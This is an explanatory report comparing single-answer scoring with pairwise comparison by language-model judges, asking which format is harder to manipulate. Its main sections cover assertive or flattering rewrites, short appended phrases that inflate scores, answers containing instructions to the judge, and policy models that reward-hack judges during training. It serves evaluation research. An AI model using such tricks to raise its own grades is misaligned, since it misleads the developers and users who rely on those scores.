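# Scoring answers one at a time or comparing them in pairs: which automated evaluation is harder to manipulate

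## How a language model grades answers, by score or by comparison

In the practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge", developers prompt one large language model, the judge, to grade the answers of others. The judge receives a question, one or two answers to it, and instructions on what counts as a good answer, and it returns a score or a verdict. These results rank models on public leaderboards, show developers whether a new version of a model is worse than the last, and serve as the reward signal when developers train a model.

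Language model judges are meant to combine the strengths of two older methods, reading roughly as closely as human experts for roughly the price of automatic metrics. Experts are expensive, hard to hire in large numbers and not always consistent, as Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are cheap and consistent, but word overlap is a poor guide to the quality of a story or a set of instructions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments of such judges in industry.

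Using a grade to decide a ranking or a reward creates an incentive to manipulate the grade. Manipulation here means changing an answer to raise its grade without improving its quality. The two common grading formats are scoring each answer alone and comparing two answers side by side, and researchers disagree about which is harder to manipulate.

### Scoring one answer at a time

In pointwise scoring, also called absolute scoring, the judge sees one answer and scores it on a fixed scale. Gu and colleagues list 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10 as common ranges, with 0–100 for finer scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) prints a typical prompt in full. Under that prompt, the judge must consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and return a single integer from 0 to 100.

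In an invented example, a user asks why the sky is blue at noon and red at sunset. Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and that at sunset the light crosses so much air that most of the blue has scattered away before it arrives. Answer B is also correct but slightly less complete. It explains noon the same way, but on sunset it says only that the light travels further, leaving the reader to work out why that turns the sky red.

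Suppose the judge scores from 1 to 7. An evaluator can simply take the number that the judge writes, say 6 for answer A. Or the evaluator can look underneath it, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next. If the judge puts probability 0.2 on 5, 0.5 on 6 and 0.3 on 7, the weighted score is

$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 7 = 6.1.$$

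Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, give the general formula as $\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,P(k)$, where $K$ is the highest possible score, $P(k)$ is the probability of score $k$, and the probabilities add up to 1. For answer B, the judge might put 0.3 on 5, 0.6 on 6 and 0.1 on 7, which gives 5.8. Both answers have a written score of 6, but A has the higher weighted score.

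Two answers often get the same written score but different averages. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, give an example in which both answers get a written 5 but their averages are 3.84 and 3.31. They tested four judges on pairs of answers with a known human preference. When GPT-4o scored on a nine-point scale without written reasoning, the written scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one test set. On those tied pairs, the averages had 72% accuracy. Over that whole set, averaging raised accuracy from 84% to 88%.

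Not every provider exposes these probabilities. Raina and colleagues used written scores for GPT-3.5 for this reason, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) left GPT models out as judges partly because of it. So two studies can both report "absolute scores" but have obtained them in different ways.

### Comparing two answers

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Some evaluators force a choice, while others allow a tie. Gu and colleagues also describe a version in which the judge can distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* uses a pairwise prompt that allows a tie only if the answers are truly indistinguishable. In a hybrid format, the judge reads both answers in one prompt and gives each a score. For questions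 of manipulation, this format belongs with pairwise comparison, because the judge can see each answer while scoring the other.

When comparing two answers, many judges favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs with human verdicts. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Some newer models still show the bias. Of two released in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.004 and GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.083.

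The standard remedy is an order swap: the evaluator runs the comparison twice, with the answers in opposite positions, and combines the results. Write $F(A,B)$ for the probability that the judge gives to the answer listed first. Then Raina and colleagues estimate the probability that A is better as

$$p_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(A,B) + (1 - F(B,A))\big].$$

Suppose the judge in the sky example gives A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first. When B comes first, the judge gives B 0.5, which leaves 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A. A wins with an average of 0.6.

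Recording only the letter the judge picks discards the probability it assigned to each answer. If the judge picks different answers in the two orders, the result is a tie, even if its probabilities strongly favored one answer in one order and were nearly even in the other. Wang and colleagues found that for a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

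### Putting both formats on the same pair

Two pointwise scores can be converted into a comparison, in which the higher score wins and equal scores tie. An evaluation can set a tie band, a range within which score differences count as ties. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses this conversion. A judge rates each answer separately from 1 to 5, the higher-rated answer becomes the winner, and the researchers check that winner against a human label. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 matched the human choice 80% of the time on average over five test sets. The conversion lets researchers give the same pair of answers to both formats, tamper with one answer, and see which format then picks a different winner.

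Comparisons can also yield scores. Raina and colleagues average an answer's probability of beating each of its rivals and treat the result as its quality. This method requires more calls to the judge. Sixteen summaries of one article need 16 calls for pointwise scoring, but 240 for comparison if every pair runs in both orders.

The two formats also suit different tasks. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparing pairs is central to collecting preferences for training, while scoring answers separately matters when a task needs a calibrated absolute judgment, such as grading students' work. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that an evaluator sometimes has no second answer to compare with.

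### What the judge measures an answer against

"Pointwise" means only that the judge sees one answer at a time. Evaluators differ in what the score measures.

A holistic score is one overall number without item-by-item criteria. The 0–100 prompt above produces one because it mentions four qualities but leaves their weighting to the judge. A rubric replaces some of that discretion with written criteria, though the word has two rather different meanings.

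One kind of rubric defines in advance what the scores on a scale mean. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gives an example for student essays, in which a 6 for the writer's position means "clear, insightful, and consistent", a 4 means adequate with competent reasoning, and a 2 means vague or seriously limited. The judge still gives one number for each quality.

The other kind is a checklist, whose items the judge marks as met or not met. For the sky question it might have two items: the answer says that air scatters blue light more than red, and the answer says why a longer path through air leaves the light red. A meets both and B meets one. The checklist shows a difference that the written scores of 6 and 6 hid, but only because whoever wrote it thought of the second item. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, computes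 a model's score as the percentage of checklist items met, pooled over all the questions. The paper contrasts this with a set-up in which the judge reads a checklist as guidance and then returns one score from 1 to 10, which this report still counts as a single overall score.

Checklists also differ in how the judge marks them. Prosa's judge marks all the items for an answer in one call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge handles each item in a separate call and writes a short critique before its true-or-false verdict. Terminology varies too. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics into holistic, analytic and atomic. Their atomic rubrics are checklists, but they call a rubric "analytic" if the judge scores several qualities separately, with or without a description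 of each level.

The layout of the criteria may matter little compared with their content. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports a test in which judges graded reports against the same six hand-written checks in three layouts. Judges passed 95.8% of the correct reports with a yes/no checklist, 97.9% with a paragraph read holistically, and 95.8% with each check scored from 1 to 5. They caught every flawed report in all three layouts. Without the checks, a Sonnet judge (one of Anthropic's Claude models) asked for a free-form verdict passed every report that had missed a finding. These were ordinary flaws, and nobody was trying to fool the judge.

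The robustness studies have mostly tested the plainest version of absolute scoring, in which the judge gives one score against one stated criterion. Two head-to-head studies, for example, used this version. Tripathi and colleagues, in their test of instruction-following, asked for a score from 1 to 7 for how well an answer obeyed the formatting instructions. Raina and colleagues asked for one quality at a time, such as the consistency of a summary or its overall quality. These results may not carry over to a judge with a twelve-item checklist.

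### Ways to manipulate an answer

A style edit changes the tone, length or wording of an answer and is meant to leave the content unchanged. Tripathi and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to sound more assertive, to be wordier and more complex, or to be more flattering and agreeable. They told it not to change the facts, even to correct mistakes. After such an edit, Answer B could discuss atmospheric optics confidently and at length but still not explain the red.

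A plausible answer to the wrong question, such as an excellent explanation of why the sea looks blue when the user asked something else, is fluent and may well be accurate. Its content fails because it doesn't address the user's question, and a judge can catch this only by checking the answer against the prompt.

Appended adversarial phrases are short strings of words at the end of an answer that raise its grade without adding anything to its content. Raina and colleagues studied phrases that work on many different answers, whatever those answers say. An answer can also contain instructions to the judge to return a particular verdict. When these instructions work, it is because the judge reads the answer and its own grading instructions as one stream of text.

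If developers use a judge's scores as the reward in training, a model can also drift towards whatever the judge rewards without anyone intending to fool it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases (towards length or flattery, for example) and random noise. Training raises the total, but it can do so by increasing the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls.

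Measuring this requires a source of truth that is not used in training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) hides an answer key from both the judge and the model in training, and tracks the gap between the share of answers that the judge accepts and the share that are correct. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhou (2026) in which Qwen3 models trained on school mathematics problems raised the judge's pass rate while their accuracy did not change. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before they score earned nearly the maximum reward, and a stronger outside judge also rated them increasingly highly. The same outside judge revealed severe reward hacking in models trained against judges that did not reason. But *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* attributes the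 gains under reasoning judges partly to adversarial outputs, so the outside judge may have been fooled as well.

### Flips and flip rates

Most comparisons of the two formats count flips, which are cases where the judge changes which of two answers it ranks higher. The flip rate is the share of answer pairs that flip.

Suppose answer B in the sky example had a more confident tone, and the judge now puts 0.55 on A when A comes first and 0.65 on B when B comes first. The second result leaves 0.35 for A, so A's average is half of 0.55 + 0.35, or 0.45, and the pairwise verdict flips to B. When the judge scores B alone, it now puts probability 0.2 on 5, 0.7 on 6 and 0.1 on 7. B's weighted score rises from 5.8 to 5.9, which is still below A's 6.1, so the ranking by weighted score doesn't flip. The written scores are both still 6. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic, and others would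 flip the weighted scores too. For example, with 0.1 on 5, 0.6 on 6 and 0.3 on 7, B would reach 6.2.

Published flip rates do not all measure the same thing. Tripathi and colleagues record which answer the judge prefers, give the losing answer a style edit, and count a flip if the judge now prefers the edited answer. A losing answer that only reaches a tie does not count. Their judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and pairwise verdicts flipped more often than scores. Norman and colleagues report a position flip rate, which is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap positions, with no edits to either.

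Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses the term in yet another sense. He gave the same pair to the same judge 50 times and measured the share of runs that disagreed with the majority verdict. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, the average was 13.6%, and for each judge 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20%. The study is small, the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied at random between runs, so the figure combines position effects with randomness. Still, the verdicts changed often even though the answers did not, so a manipulation study that reports flips after an edit needs a comparison figure. One way to get it is to make a neutral edit, a rewording that should favour neither answer. If verdicts flip nearly as often after a neutral edit as after a flattering one, the flattery caused few of the flips.

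## The case that separate scores are harder to manipulate

A judge that must pick the better of two answers has to find some difference between them. If one is right and the other wrong, the important difference is obvious. If both are about equally good, they may differ mostly in tone or length, and the judge may choose on that basis. A judge that scores one answer sees only the question, the answer and the scale. A confident tone may still raise the score, but there is no less confident answer next to it to make the tone stand out.

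*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) likens pairwise evaluation to a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two candidates for an engineering job may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. The paper cites psychological studies from the 1970s in which people who compared options directly often focused on superficial features instead of evaluating each option thoroughly.

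The argument needs an assumption that is easy to miss: the judge must give style more weight when it compares than when it scores. Suppose a judge's opinion of an answer is $q + ws$, where $q$ is the answer's quality, $s$ is how confident it sounds, and $w$ is the weight the judge gives to confidence. Answer A is better and answer B is more confident. B gets the higher score if

$$w(s_B - s_A) > q_A - q_B.$$

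A judge that compared the answers by the same formula would pick B under the same condition, so neither format would be easier to manipulate. The formats differ only if $w$ rises when the answers are side by side. Suppose A is ahead by 0.5 on quality, and an edit puts B ahead by 1 on confidence. If $w$ is 0.2 for scoring and 0.7 for comparing, A keeps the higher score but B wins the comparison. If judges behave this way, style edits should change the winner more often in comparisons than in separate scoring, especially when the answers are close in quality.

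Judges pick winners even when their own scores for two answers are almost equal. In Yagubyan's repeated trials, the average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges still chose winners in direct comparison. But a small gap in scores doesn't prove that the answers are equally good. On 7,000 matched pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, comparisons detected real differences that the scores did not show.

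There is also some evidence that a judge's opinion of an answer depends on the answer shown beside it. If a judge applied one fixed formula to every answer, its comparisons would never run in a circle, where it prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts that each come with several answers. They found circles in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter judge. Separate scores can't form a circle, because numbers have an order.

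They also had the judges rank three answers. Swapping out one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on whether the swapped answer came first or last. Some of these reversals and circles may be random variation, which the tests did not measure separately.

People do not always compare answers the way the interviewer does. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) found cases in which human annotators rated the denser of two answers higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing them. So the interview story is only a hypothesis about language models, and it must be tested on them.

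### Style edits to the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues call the error they are looking for "distracted evaluation". Suppose a judge has to apply a criterion $p$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and an edit turns $y$ into $y_f$ without changing how well it meets $p$. The judge is distracted if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p),$$

where $R$ is the score or ranking that the judge gives.

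The main experiment used the part of MT-Bench with human verdicts. It has 80 questions and answers from six models, including GPT-4, Claude v1 and LLaMA-13B. OpenAI's o3-mini made the style edits to whichever answer a judge had ranked lower, and a flip meant that the judge now preferred the edited answer.

One published example is a puzzle about how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The correct number is 38, but the original answer gives 15. The assertive version calls it "indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". The wordy version reaches 15 "upon meticulous examination of the conditions". The flattering version thanks the user for an interesting problem before giving 15.

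Style edits flipped about 35% of the comparisons and about 9% of the rankings from separate scores. The table gives the share flipped for each judge, with separate scores before the slash and comparisons after it.

| Judge | More assertive (%) | Wordier (%) | More flattering (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 31.0 | 10.5 / 34.0 | 9.3 / 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 / 42.5 | 12.0 / 39.0 | 7.5 / 32.0 | 8.8 / 37.8 |
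| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0 / 41.0 | 9.0 / 35.5 | 10.5 / 37.5 | 10.2 / 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 35.2 | 10.2 / 36.0 | 8.9 / 32.3 |

The lowest pairwise figure in the table, 25.5%, is more than twice the highest pointwise figure, 12.0%. Using a larger judge did not consistently help, since the larger model's comparisons flipped more often than the smaller one's among the Llama judges but less often among the Qwen judges.

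It is harder to say how much of the 35% is due to style, because the experiment had no neutral edit. The researchers read the judges' probabilities directly and combined both answer orders, which should remove most of the run-to-run randomness that Yagubyan measured. But almost any rewrite could change the verdict on a close pair, and since o3-mini rewrote only losing answers, every changed verdict counted as a success for the style edit.

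The averages for the three edits are also suspiciously close. Across the four judges, assertiveness flipped 35.5% of comparisons, wordiness 35.2% and flattery 34.9%. It would be a coincidence if such different edits had nearly the same effect, but less surprising if the judges simply preferred text that o3-mini had rewritten. The figures for individual judges vary by edit, from 25.5% to 42.5% for assertiveness, so the style must matter to some extent. But a neutral rewrite by the same model would have shown how much of the effect comes from the style.

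The edits may also have changed the quality of the answers. Tripathi and colleagues report no independent check that o3-mini preserved the content of the MT-Bench answers. Because o3-mini is a much stronger model than LLaMA-13B, its rewrites may have made muddled answers easier to follow. In those cases, a flip would be fair and leaving the score unchanged would be a mistake. The edits could instead have lowered quality, since calling a wrong answer "indisputable" is arguably worse than just giving it. Finally, not counting ties as flips may favour whichever format produces more ties.

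### Confident answers that break the rules

Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty because a program can check which answer is better. They adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple text checks can verify. Each prompt has a question and three formatting rules. One prompt asks for a portable camera advertisement that capitalises no more than four words, is enclosed in double quotation marks and includes the word "innovative". The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting.

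In the first version of the test, both answers followed all three rules, which were the only criterion that counted, but one answer had a style edit. In direct comparison, the judges tended to prefer the edited answer. Assertiveness worked best on the larger judges, while the smaller ones often favoured wordiness. When the judges scored the answers separately, most pairs tied.

The harder version compared a good answer with a bad one. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three rules and three answers that broke one, two or all of them. It then made only the rule-breaking answers more assertive. A judge was right if it ranked the compliant answer higher, so this test measured errors, whereas the MT-Bench experiment could measure only changes in the judge's verdict.

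Without the assertive edits, both formats usually identified the compliant answer, especially when the other answer had broken several rules. With the edits, comparisons by Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B became much less accurate, especially when the bad answer had broken only one or two rules. The accuracy of separate scores barely changed. The theory about attention to differences predicts this pattern, because a confident tone can outweigh one broken rule but not three.

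Even here, some edits changed more than style. One prompt, about the Arctic climate, forbids the words "yes" and "no". The published assertive version calls the region "no place for the faint of heart", which violates a literal reading of the rule. In the camera example, the assertive rewrite of one answer drops the required word "innovative", which the original included. Both slips make the edited answer worse, so they can't justify a judge's shift towards preferring it. But they may have helped keep the separate scores low, which would make pointwise scoring look slightly more resistant to style than it was.

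Separate scoring also works particularly well for checking formatting. To check whether an advertisement contains the word "innovative", a judge needs only the advertisement. There is no such fixed standard for whether a short story is moving or an explanation is clear, so a second answer could give the judge something to compare against. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for tasks such as instruction-following and correctness, and leave factuality and reasoning for later tests.

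### A leaderboard after restyling

Flip rates of this size could reorder a leaderboard. Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points. If a model wins a share $p$ of its comparisons against some rival, its rating relative to that rival is

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a model wins 30 of 100 comparisons with a rival and loses the other 70, which puts it 147 points below the rival. Its developer then makes all its answers more assertive. If 35% of the losses become wins, the model gains 24.5 wins, for a total of 54.5, and ends up 31 points above the rival. If only 9% do, it gains 6.3 wins and is still 98 points below. This assumes that the edit never turns a win into a loss and that the rival does not restyle its own answers.

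Tripathi and colleagues tested this on the six MT-Bench models, with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as judges. They converted the pointwise scores into wins and losses so that both formats produced Elo ratings. Then they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and rated everything again. The bottom three under pairwise comparison, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, climbed considerably, while the bottom three under pointwise scoring shifted less.

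But the three models were not the same in both formats. The pointwise ranking had GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 at the bottom, so the experiment restyled GPT-4 in the pointwise format and Alpaca-13B in the pairwise one. Some of the difference in movement may come from this choice of models. The pointwise ranking was also wrong before any answers were edited, because it placed Alpaca-13B, an early open model far weaker than GPT-4, above GPT-4. The leaderboard test therefore shows that the pointwise ranking was stable but gives little reason to trust its order.

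These experiments cover three style features and four judges from two model families. None of the judges wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, although many evaluators ask for that. Tripathi and colleagues say they also left out GPT judges because they lacked access to the models' probabilities, because GPT models had written or edited the test answers, and because those models had a strong position bias.

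### Polished answers that miss the instruction

Jeong and colleagues did test GPT judges, using a different kind of misleading answer. Their test set, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it but looks better on the surface. In the largest group, of 134 pairs, the misleading answer responds to a similar but different instruction. People labelled which answer in each pair is right, and ties were not allowed.

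For pointwise scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the probability-weighted average. Both prompts contained the same general rules, including one to put following the instruction precisely ahead of helpfulness and detail. The paper first appeared in 2024 and then in a workshop volume in November 2025. The table's last column converts its percentages back into numbers of pairs.

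| Judge | Pointwise accuracy (%) | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Extra pairs right with pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.35 | 36.05 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.44 | 48.59 | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 6 |

All five judges did better with separate scores. When GPT-3.5 compared answers in pairs, its accuracy was well below the 50% expected by chance, which means it chose the misleading answers more often than not. Its accuracy with separate scores was about 50%, so scoring separately removed this bias but did not enable it to tell which answer followed the instruction.

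The advantage of separate scoring shrinks as the judges improve, and with GPT-4o it is only six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance. Some shrinkage is inevitable as both formats approach a perfect score, but the gap also narrows relative to the number of mistakes. GPT-4o-mini made 46% more mistakes when comparing than when scoring (102 against 70), GPT-4 made 29% more (71 against 55), and GPT-4o made 15% more (45 against 39).

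The main results list Llama 3.1 at 48.59% for pairwise comparison, but a later table covering only Llama models lists it at 61.44%, which would mean that separate scoring gave this judge no advantage. The later row is almost certainly mislabelled. Its total matches the pointwise total exactly, and its figure for the neighbouring-instruction group, 52.99%, appears under pointwise in the full breakdown. The chart in the 2025 version also shows a gap of 12.8 points for this judge, which fits scores of 61.44% for pointwise and 48.59% for pairwise.

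The advantage of separate scores also varies across the 319 pairs. On the neighbouring-instruction group, GPT-4o-mini was right 77.61% of the time when scoring and 62.69% when comparing. On a group of 47 pairs built around unhelpful outputs from GPT-4, separate scores had no advantage with any of the four GPT judges. Comparisons did equally well with GPT-4 and got one or two more pairs right with the other three. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to grade answers, was more accurate overall with separate scores, at 48.90% against 39.19%, but got one more pair right with comparisons on the unhelpful outputs. The differences on the unhelpful outputs are tiny, but none favours separate scores.

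Prompt wording also made a large difference. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts and ran GPT-3.5 again, its pointwise accuracy fell to 46.08% and its pairwise accuracy rose to 42.32%. The pointwise lead dropped from 52 pairs to 12, with the same answers and the same judge. They report this check only for GPT-3.5, so readers can't tell whether the stronger judges' leads, which were smaller to begin with, would survive a paraphrase.

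Separate scoring also loses its lead on ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, where nobody had selected the worse answer to mislead, the same GPT judges agreed with people more often when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored them separately.

### Judges that describe the flaw and still choose the answer

A judge might lose accuracy in comparisons because it misses the misleading answer's flaws, or because it detects them but gives them too little weight. To find out which, Jeong and colleagues prompted a pairwise judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before its verdict. The reported accuracy figures indicate that this judge was GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers then read 100 randomly chosen explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws of the answer it chose.

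One published case shows how this can happen. The instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its route. The other lists self-driving cars, facial recognition, voice assistants and uses in medicine and finance. The human label favours the vacuum cleaner answer because the instruction asks for a single example. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it chose the list for its breadth and said the vacuum cleaner answer lacked variety. But when it evaluated the list alone, it criticised the list for going beyond the instruction.

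In another case, the task was to paraphrase one sentence about the growing importance of AI. One answer did so, while the other strayed into healthcare, finance and transport. The pairwise judge preferred the second answer for providing additional context.

This is the most direct evidence for the explanation based on attention to differences. It fits the weighting model better than a simple failure to read, because a judge that can name the flaw has taken it into account but given something else more weight. Reasoning aloud did little to correct this. The strengths-and-weaknesses prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.05% to 40.12%, still far below the 52.35% it reached with separate scores. A more general request to explain before choosing lowered the pairwise accuracy of all four GPT judges, with GPT-4o-mini falling from 68.03% to 63.01%.

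The figure of 64 is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The prompt required the judge to list weaknesses in both answers, so it would have criticized the misleading answer anyway. Listing a real flaw doesn't show that the judge gave it any importance. The researchers did not do the same count for correct verdicts, where the judge may have described flaws just as often. The explanation a model writes before its verdict also may not determine the verdict.

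Some of the labels are also debatable. One instruction was to write a witty headline for an article about a study that found spinach increases intelligence. People preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" The judge preferred a headline that opened with the pun "Spinach It To Win" and then stated the finding. A reasonable editor could side with the judge, because the headline people preferred turns the finding into a question.

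### Evidence from newer judges

The judges in these two studies date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a direct rerun of either study with frontier judges from 2026. The older results do not clearly predict what a rerun would find. Jeong and colleagues found a gap that narrowed as judges improved, but Tripathi and colleagues found no such trend between models of 3 billion and about 70 billion parameters. The two studies also used different manipulations, so a newer judge might have learned to spot an answer to the wrong question and still be vulnerable to a confident tone.

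*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports 2026 experiments on the same test set, also with older judges. Eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and GLM families compared the LLMBar-Adversarial pairs in both answer orders. With a standard comparison prompt, they picked the right answer in 61.7% of these pairs on average, and in 83.1% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs.

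Their accuracy depended heavily on the wording of that prompt. On the adversarial pairs, it fell to 54.0% with a prompt from another benchmark and rose to 67.8% with one that told the judges to check instruction-following, factual accuracy and verbosity. That difference of almost 14 points is larger than the gap Jeong and colleagues found between formats for any judge except GPT-3.5, so rewriting a poor comparison prompt may help as much as switching to separate scores.

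The closest thing to a test of 2026 judges is a study of speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026). Models including Gemini 3.1 judged recordings that differed in controlled ways, such as volume, emotion and richness of content. Comparisons often revealed preferences that were weak or absent in the separate scores. Judges chose the recording with richer content in 57% to 85% of comparisons, but the separate scores did not consistently favour it, and Gemini 2.5's scores leaned towards concise speech. Gemini 3.1's scores and comparisons of the same items were only weakly correlated (0.14).

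As in the text studies, direct comparison brought out preferences that did not show up in separate scores. Not all of these preferences are clearly errors, since richer content may be a real merit. The speaker's manner also affected some separate scores. SQ-LLM, another of the speech judges, preferred the sad recording to the neutral one in only 33% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and it also gave sad speech significantly lower scores when rating recordings separately.

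An unchanged score does not necessarily mean that a judge has resisted a manipulation. SQ-LLM gave louder recordings the same average score as the originals, but in direct comparisons it preferred the louder version 59% of the time. The paper attributes the identical averages to a ceiling in the pointwise scale, which hid this preference.

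## The case that direct comparison is harder to manipulate

When a judge scores one answer at a time, a manipulator can aim for the top of the scale. A phrase that pushes the judge towards that score works regardless of the other answers. In a pairwise comparison, the manipulated answer must beat whichever answer it is paired with, and must do so in both positions if the evaluator repeats the comparison with the order swapped.

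The second answer can also give the judge a reference point. If it is an ordinary answer, it shows the judge what a normal reply to the question looks like, and a stray phrase at the end of the other answer may then look like a defect. A judge that sees only one answer about the sky has to decide what separates a 5 from a 6, and it may apply a different standard from one answer to the next. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) treats this inconsistency as a reason to train small pointwise judges on pairs.

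Having to beat every opponent is a smaller obstacle than it seems. If a phrase raised the judge's opinion of any text by the same amount in both formats, it would help against every opponent, whether the answer containing it came first or second. The argument that direct comparison is harder to manipulate therefore has to assume that judges give stray words less weight when they can see another answer. This can be true even if judges give style more weight when they compare.

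### A short phrase added to any text

Raina and colleagues appended phrases of one to four words to texts from two test sets. SummEval has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The main judge was FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters, which gave probability-weighted scores out of 5 and compared answers in both orders. The researchers tailored the phrases to each format, so comparison did not get the easier test of resisting phrases designed for scoring.

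The table shows the effect of the four-word phrases.

| Test set and quality judged | Average score out of 5, before and after | Average chance of winning a comparison (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 3.73 / 4.74 | 50.00 / 51.34 |
| SummEval, consistency | 3.88 / 4.35 | 50.00 / 57.10 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 2.93 / 4.63 | 50.00 / 53.94 |
| TopicalChat, continuity | 3.02 / 4.32 | 50.00 / 54.06 |

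Points on a scale and chances of winning are different units, so Raina and colleagues also use a measure that works for both formats, the average rank of the manipulated text. They add the phrase to one of the 16 summaries of a passage, leave the other 15 alone, and see where the edited summary comes when the judge ranks all 16. They repeat this for every summary and every passage, and take the average:

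$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n^{(m)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of passages, $N$ is the number of texts per passage, and $r_n^{(m)}$ is the rank of text $n$ for passage $m$ when only that text contains the phrase. A phrase with no effect leaves the average rank in the middle, which is 8.5 for 16 summaries and 3.5 for six replies. A phrase that always puts its text first gives an average rank of 1.

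Adding the phrases for overall quality improved the average rank under pointwise scoring from 8.50 to 1.03 on SummEval and from 3.50 to 1.07 on TopicalChat, so almost any summary or reply came first, however bad it was. Under pairwise comparison, the average rank improved only to 7.96 on SummEval and 3.16 on TopicalChat.

The SummEval figure of 7.96 slightly understates how vulnerable comparison was to manipulation. A three-word phrase did more damage than the four-word one, with a 54.48% chance of winning and an average rank of 6.97, and the phrase for consistency reached an average rank of 6.32. A two-word phrase worsened the average rank to 9.75. Under pointwise scoring, a two-word phrase achieved an average rank of 1.18.

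Average rank can also make a small change in score look large. Before any manipulation, the 16 summarisation systems had average overall scores between 3.61 and 3.79, so a rise of one point moved a summary above nearly all the others. On consistency, a two-word phrase raised the average score by only 0.34 but moved the average rank from 8.50 to 2.49. If the scores had been more spread out, the same rise would have gained fewer places.

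Poor scoring by FlanT5-xl doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. On SummEval's overall quality, its scores did follow human ratings much less closely than its comparisons did. But on TopicalChat's continuity, the two formats were about equally good, with correlations of 0.432 for scores and 0.435 for comparisons, and the phrase still added 1.30 points to the average score and only four percentage points to the chance of winning.

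### How much protection comes from swapping the order

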